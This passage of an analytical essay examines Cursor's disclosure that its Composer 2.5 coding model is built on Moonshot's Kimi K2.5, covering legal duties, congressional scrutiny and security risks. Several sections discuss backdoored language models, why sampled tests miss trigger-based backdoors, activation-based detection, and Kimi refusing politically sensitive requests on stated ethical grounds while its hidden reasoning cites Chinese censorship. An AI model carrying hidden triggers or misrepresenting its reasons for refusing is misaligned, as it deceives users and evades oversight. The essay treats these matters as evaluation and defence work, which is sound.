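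The appeal depends largely on how strictly a court should examine such laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued in July that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). American courts are usually less strict about rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the court's decision on this question to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

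Bonta's argument applies well to Composer. A business choosing a coding model may want to know whether the developer trained it on private code or licensed material, but cannot find out by using the model. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces a brief supporting the law, argues more broadly that large technology companies control most of what the public can learn about their systems.

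xAI's worry about trade secrets is a better objection to publishing an exact recipe than to publishing a high-level summary. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, supports the law and is not a neutral source, but if Cursor's two main competitors can write such summaries, it is harder to argue that Cursor can't.

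In July, CAIDP expected the appeals court to decide later in the year. The outcome now matters to Cursor in another way, because since its sale in August it has had the same owner as xAI, which brought the case and is arguing against having to publish this information. Cursor was still independent when it released Composer 2.5 in May, so xAI's objections don't explain what Cursor left out then.

### What Cursor owed its customers

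A customer can't enforce Moonshot's licence, and European and Californian regulators may never look at Composer. Rules against misleading sales practices give customers a more basic protection. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions.

These rules don't generally require a company to list its suppliers, just as a carmaker doesn't have to name the maker of the gearbox. An omission becomes a problem when it leaves a false impression that matters to buyers. A critic could argue that Cursor let customers believe Composer 2 was entirely its own by describing its first continued pretraining run without mentioning Kimi. The critic would also have to show that the model's origin affected customers' decisions. It plainly did for some, since certain businesses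 restrict which suppliers' models can be used on their code, but many programmers care only whether the model works.

The same complaint about Composer 2.5 is much weaker, because Cursor named the base model in its launch post, on its forum and on the product page.

The documentation page is the exception, because it doesn't name Kimi. It calls Composer 2.5 "Cursor's own agentic model" and lists Cursor as the provider. Both statements are defensible, since Cursor did most of the training and, on the calculation above, is also the model's provider under European law. But a reader who saw only that page could get the impression that no other developer was involved.

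This omission is probably not enough for a successful legal claim, because Cursor named Kimi openly elsewhere. It is still a practical fault, since an administrator deciding which models a company's programmers may use is at least as likely to consult the documentation as a launch post from May. Cursor could fix the page by adding one line naming the base model.

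## Why the Chinese origin of the base model mattered to customers and lawmakers

Some companies don't allow Chinese AI models on their code, so their administrators need to know that Composer 2.5 derives from one. Whether other customers need to know depends on what could go wrong. Their code might reach a Chinese company, the model might have hidden behaviour, its answers might reflect Chinese censorship, or a government might restrict its use.

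On 29 April 2026, shortly before Composer 2.5 came out, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) sent Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, a letter about Composer 2 and its base model. They objected that Cursor had confirmed the model's origin only after an outsider discovered it. They also pointed out that Moonshot was one of the laboratories accused of distilling American models. The same day, House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) quoted a charge that the two companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

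Several of the committees' questions concerned disclosure:

| What the committees asked about | What Cursor had said publicly by 18 May |
|---|---|
| Internal messages on whether and when to reveal the model's origin | Sanger had called the omission "a miss" |
| Tests of Chinese models for backdoors, or the reasons for not running any | Nothing in the launch post for Composer 2.5 |
| Steps to show users each model's identity and country while it processes their data | The model picker named Composer but not Kimi |
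| Steps to tell customers the full provenance of every model, including the developer's nationality and any government ties | The launch post named Kimi K2.5 and Moonshot, but Cursor had named no base for Composer 1 or 1.5 |

The committees wanted the documents by 13 May and a briefing by 20 May. Cursor launched Composer 2.5 on 18 May and named Kimi in the launch post, while Congress was asking why it had not done so before. The timing is another reason to treat the mention of Kimi as weak evidence of what Cursor would disclose without being asked.

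### Where a customer's code goes

Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* described the lawmakers as concerned about sharing data with AI companies in China. That concern would apply to someone using Moonshot's own app, but it doesn't fit Composer well. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's parameters as files, and a copy running on someone else's machines has no built-in connection to Moonshot.

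Cursor stated on a June 2026 version of its *Security* page that none of its infrastructure was in China, that it did not directly use any Chinese company to process data, and that, as far as it knew, its suppliers didn't either. Fireworks hosted Cursor's own models in the United States, Tokyo and Europe. Another version of the page also lists Baseten and Together as hosts. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* places the machines that generated rollouts in the United States and Europe, but this concerns training, not customers' requests.

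These are Cursor's own statements, but the committees broadly agreed. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees said that user data is much less likely to go straight to China if the model runs in the United States. The lawmakers were very critical of Chinese models, so they had no reason to play down the risk.

A coding agent could still send data out by itself, because it runs commands on the user's computer. But it would do so only if someone had trained it to, so this is a concern about hidden behaviour.

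### A leak that began with an American supplier

The one serious leak of user data that Cursor has described this autumn began at Fireworks, an American company. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, dated 13 November 2026, Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. An attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks. The records were mostly from 2025 and came from users who had Privacy Mode off.

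A few of the records contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. Starting from these, the attacker got into some of Cursor's business tools, archived source code and customer support data. On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

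Cursor said that session records leaked for under 0.05% of users, and that the attacker had not reached live requests or the code of users with Privacy Mode on. Cursor also moved all its inference (running finished models) away from Fireworks, so the June list of hosts is out of date.

None of these events depended on who had trained the base model. A customer who had checked only for Chinese suppliers would have found Fireworks acceptable and still been exposed. Cursor also confirmed that it kept sessions it was permitted to train on and shared some of them with Fireworks, but its account does not establish that any of those sessions went into Composer 2.5.

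The move away from Fireworks also raises a question about the licence, because Moonshot had said that Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks.

### Hidden behaviour in the weights

In *Composer 1 LLM security*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer who signed as Shawn asked whether a model with a Chinese base might insert vulnerabilities into the code it wrote. The staff reply listed where Cursor's models run, the company's security certification and Privacy Mode. This didn't answer the question, because a model writes the same code wherever it runs.

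The most relevant test is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), since it covered Kimi K2.5 itself. Booz Allen, a US government contractor, compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. The testers kept each coding task the same but changed a phrase in the instructions saying who the code was for, such as a US federal agency or a local football fan club. They counted the security flaws in the resulting code.

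Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had a vulnerability score 130% higher when the customer was a US agency. Two other Chinese models also got worse, while Claude improved. Kimi K2.5 stayed flat, and Booz Allen wrote that it "performed best overall". Booz Allen saw no backdoors from any model and had no proof that the flaws were deliberate.

This is a good result for Kimi, and Booz Allen had little reason to favor Moonshot. It recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and it sells the kind of testing it says is needed. But Booz Allen wrote in its heading that "Chinese LLMs" produce more vulnerable code for American officials, which was not true of Kimi in its own data. A reader who knew only that Composer had a Chinese base would be more worried by the report than one who knew the base was Kimi K2.5.

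The test can't rule out a rare or well-hidden flaw, however. According to the technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?*, the testers scored 1,016 runs for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model if they were evenly divided. If a model inserted a backdoor in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing none in 200 runs would be

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

which is about 5% when *p* is 1.5%. So 200 clean runs are fair evidence against a backdoor in more than 1.5% of answers, assuming the scoring would catch one. They are no evidence against a backdoor that appears only after a secret phrase, unless the testers happen to use the phrase.

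Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training a base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the internal activity of the finished version on harmless prompts. The two then matched on most subjects but differed sharply on politically sensitive Chinese ones. A pair of Llama 2 models, from the American company Meta, showed no such gap. Detecting the sensitive topic was easier than finding an unknown trigger, because the researchers had included that topic among their prompts.

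Anyone can test Kimi K2.5 directly because its parameters are public, while only Cursor and the companies it gives access to can do the same with Composer 2.5. Naming the base model therefore has a security benefit, because customers can look up outside tests of the model Cursor started from.

Cursor itself has published little about whether the base model contains a backdoor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes additional tests covering ambiguous requests, instruction following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions. These are sensible tests for a coding product, but none of them checks for a backdoor.

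Nobody has shown that Kimi contains a backdoor. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that solid evidence has never confirmed fears of backdoors in Chinese models. An agent with access to a company's source code is still worth testing for backdoors, whatever country its model comes from.

### Political bias and refusals

Evidence of censorship is much stronger. In November 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US Commerce Department, asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The figure was about 26% in Chinese, as high as for the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested, but 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

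Composer is built on K2.5, not K2 Thinking, but the two models are closely related. Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 partly on answers that K2 Thinking generated.

Booz Allen found that K2.5 refused some coding requests for political reasons. The firm wrote requests in pairs, such as one for a tool to detect a Chinese state hacking group and one for the same tool to detect a Russian group. K2.5 refused Chinese versions while accepting Russian ones. Its reasoning described subjects such as the Falun Gong religious movement as "banned in China in accordance with the law", but the user saw only a polite refusal on ethical grounds.

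The pairing is a clever design because a model with a general tendency to refuse military or police work would refuse both versions. But Booz Allen overstates the result when it writes that the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases". The highest average refusal rate in its chart is 80%.

Most programmers will never notice this, because routine code such as a retry loop doesn't involve politics. It could matter to a newspaper, a human rights group or a defence contractor. Even for them, a refusal is less dangerous than a hidden flaw, because they can see the refusal and switch to another model.

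### Whether further training removes such traits

Moving a model to American servers doesn't remove its censorship. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, cites a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when researchers ran the weights locally. Cursor trained the base model heavily, and the evidence on how such training affects censorship is mixed.

Albergotti reports an experiment by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt was about China and the other was not. DeepSeek evaded the sensitive questions or softened its answers, while the new model answered them. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Naseh and colleagues in which models distilled from DeepSeek R1 inherited its censorship.

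CTGT tested a single pair of models, so the two findings can both be right. Neither finding applies easily to Composer. A developer who distils a model can choose teacher answers that have nothing to do with politics. Cursor instead started with Kimi's parameters and changed them, so Composer began with whatever Moonshot had trained into them.

Cursor's reinforcement learning could make the model refuse less often, because an attempt that refuses a task earns no reward. This works only if some of the tasks provoke refusals. If none of them mentions Taiwan or Falun Gong, the training doesn't directly target the model's behaviour on those subjects, though so much training could still change it by accident. The same applies to a backdoor with a secret trigger, because ordinary coding tasks would almost never activate it.

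Further training alone therefore gives no assurance. CAISI and Booz Allen tested Moonshot's models, so their results may not hold for Composer 2.5. Anyone with a Cursor subscription could give Composer 2.5 paired requests like Booz Allen's and count the refusals. Cursor could run this test in an afternoon and publish the results in a system card.

### Restrictions that may come later

Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can take back the Kimi weights that Cursor has already downloaded. They could withhold later models, which would matter if Cursor wanted to build another Composer model on a newer Kimi model.

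American rules are a more immediate problem for customers. Slashdot, quoting CNBC in July 2026, noted that some government departments had banned Chinese models but companies could still use them. Booz Allen adds that the Defense Department (now the Department of War) and some other agencies apply their bans to contractors working on government systems. A contractor could unknowingly break such a ban if its code editor used a Chinese-derived model under another name.

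This is the best argument for disclosing a base model's origin, because customers bound by the rule must follow it even if the model is safe, and they can't do so without knowing the origin. The argument applies to a limited group, and they probably already couldn't use Cursor for some of their work. In April, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China observed that Cursor's public materials didn't indicate approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services.

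A ban would also need to define what counts as a Chinese model. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, but the initial parameters came from Beijing. A rule based on where a model was "developed" could be read as covering Composer 2.5 or as exempting it.

Most customers could easily stop using Composer, since Cursor's editor offers other companies' models. To replace the base model, Cursor would have to repeat its training on a new one.

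### The November report

The committees published their findings on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced them under the title "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The inquiry drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's parent, Anysphere, and on companies' internal evaluation records (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The committees also held closed meetings with agencies, industry and academics and received classified briefings. Part of their evidence is in a classified annex, which outsiders can't assess.

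The chairmen compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argue that models are harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Composer 2 fit that description quite well at its launch. The comparison is weaker on security, because a maker of network equipment can keep sending it software updates, while Moonshot can't alter Cursor's copy of Kimi.

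Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees as writing that the base of Cursor's Composer 2 "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". This is accurate, but it criticizes what Cursor did in March. By the time of the committees' report, Composer 2.5 had been on sale for six months, and Cursor had named its base from the first day. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

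The report's news was that Cursor might drop Chinese models, as CNBC reported on 20 November from an advance copy. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the committees as saying that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". This plan commits Anysphere to very little, and the committees gave no decision or timetable. Cursor didn't respond to CNBC.

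The plan would also be easier for Cursor than it might seem, because the larger model it is training from scratch needs no Chinese base and Cursor's owner, SpaceX, makes its own models. Still, Cursor gave geopolitical risk as the reason. If Cursor treats the base model's origin as a risk in its own planning, it can hardly argue that customers have no use for the same information.

The committees made 12 recommendations. Those most relevant to disclosure are a standard for model provenance and an "AI bill of materials" (Bot Mutiny and Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The latter comes from software security, where a bill of materials lists a program's components so that buyers can check for faulty ones. For Composer 2.5, such a list would have to include Kimi K2.5. The committees also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically and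 to bar them from federal systems, contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for federal exceptions.

A bill of materials would help more customers than a ban, because each customer could apply its own policy. It would also have revealed the omission in March without anyone having to intercept Cursor's traffic. None of the recommendations has legal force unless Congress or an agency adopts it.

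### Replies from those who defend Chinese open-weight models

Businesses that use Chinese models mostly justify them by their low price. Slashdot mentions executives of Coinbase and Lindy, who have openly promoted the models as a way to cut costs. The committees acknowledge that American developers offer no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance. For a company in Cursor's position in early 2026, avoiding Chinese base models would probably have meant a weaker product or a much longer wait.

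Others worry about the effects of a ban. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that dozens of technology companies signed a letter in July urging Washington not to restrict open models. The signatories included the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 companies, said a ban would be "an existential threat" to hundreds of firms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, denied that he had ever wanted a ban but called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any model, open or closed.

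Mark Montgomery, a security specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thinks the market won't solve the problem. He told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. An article in Just Security, a law and national security journal, also describes the threats as real, but argues that the government should build the evidence companies need to manage them.

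The objections to a ban are reasonable, but they don't apply to disclosure, because a company can keep using Kimi and say so, as Cursor did in May. Cheap models and free choice are easier to defend if customers know what they are choosing.

A country label can mislead. Jane Horvath, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn and formerly Apple's chief privacy officer, described Chinese models to Albergotti as "raw materials". Albergotti asks what nationality an American model has if it was distilled from a Chinese model that was distilled from an American one. Cursor did not distil Composer 2.5 from Kimi, but the model has similarly mixed origins if Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot is true and applies to K2.5. The label "Chinese" also covers both Kimi and Qwen3-Coder, which behaved very differently in Booz Allen's test. A customer learns more from the base model's exact name and version, who trained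 it further, and where it runs. A customer with a rule about Chinese models can use those facts to work out whether the rule applies.
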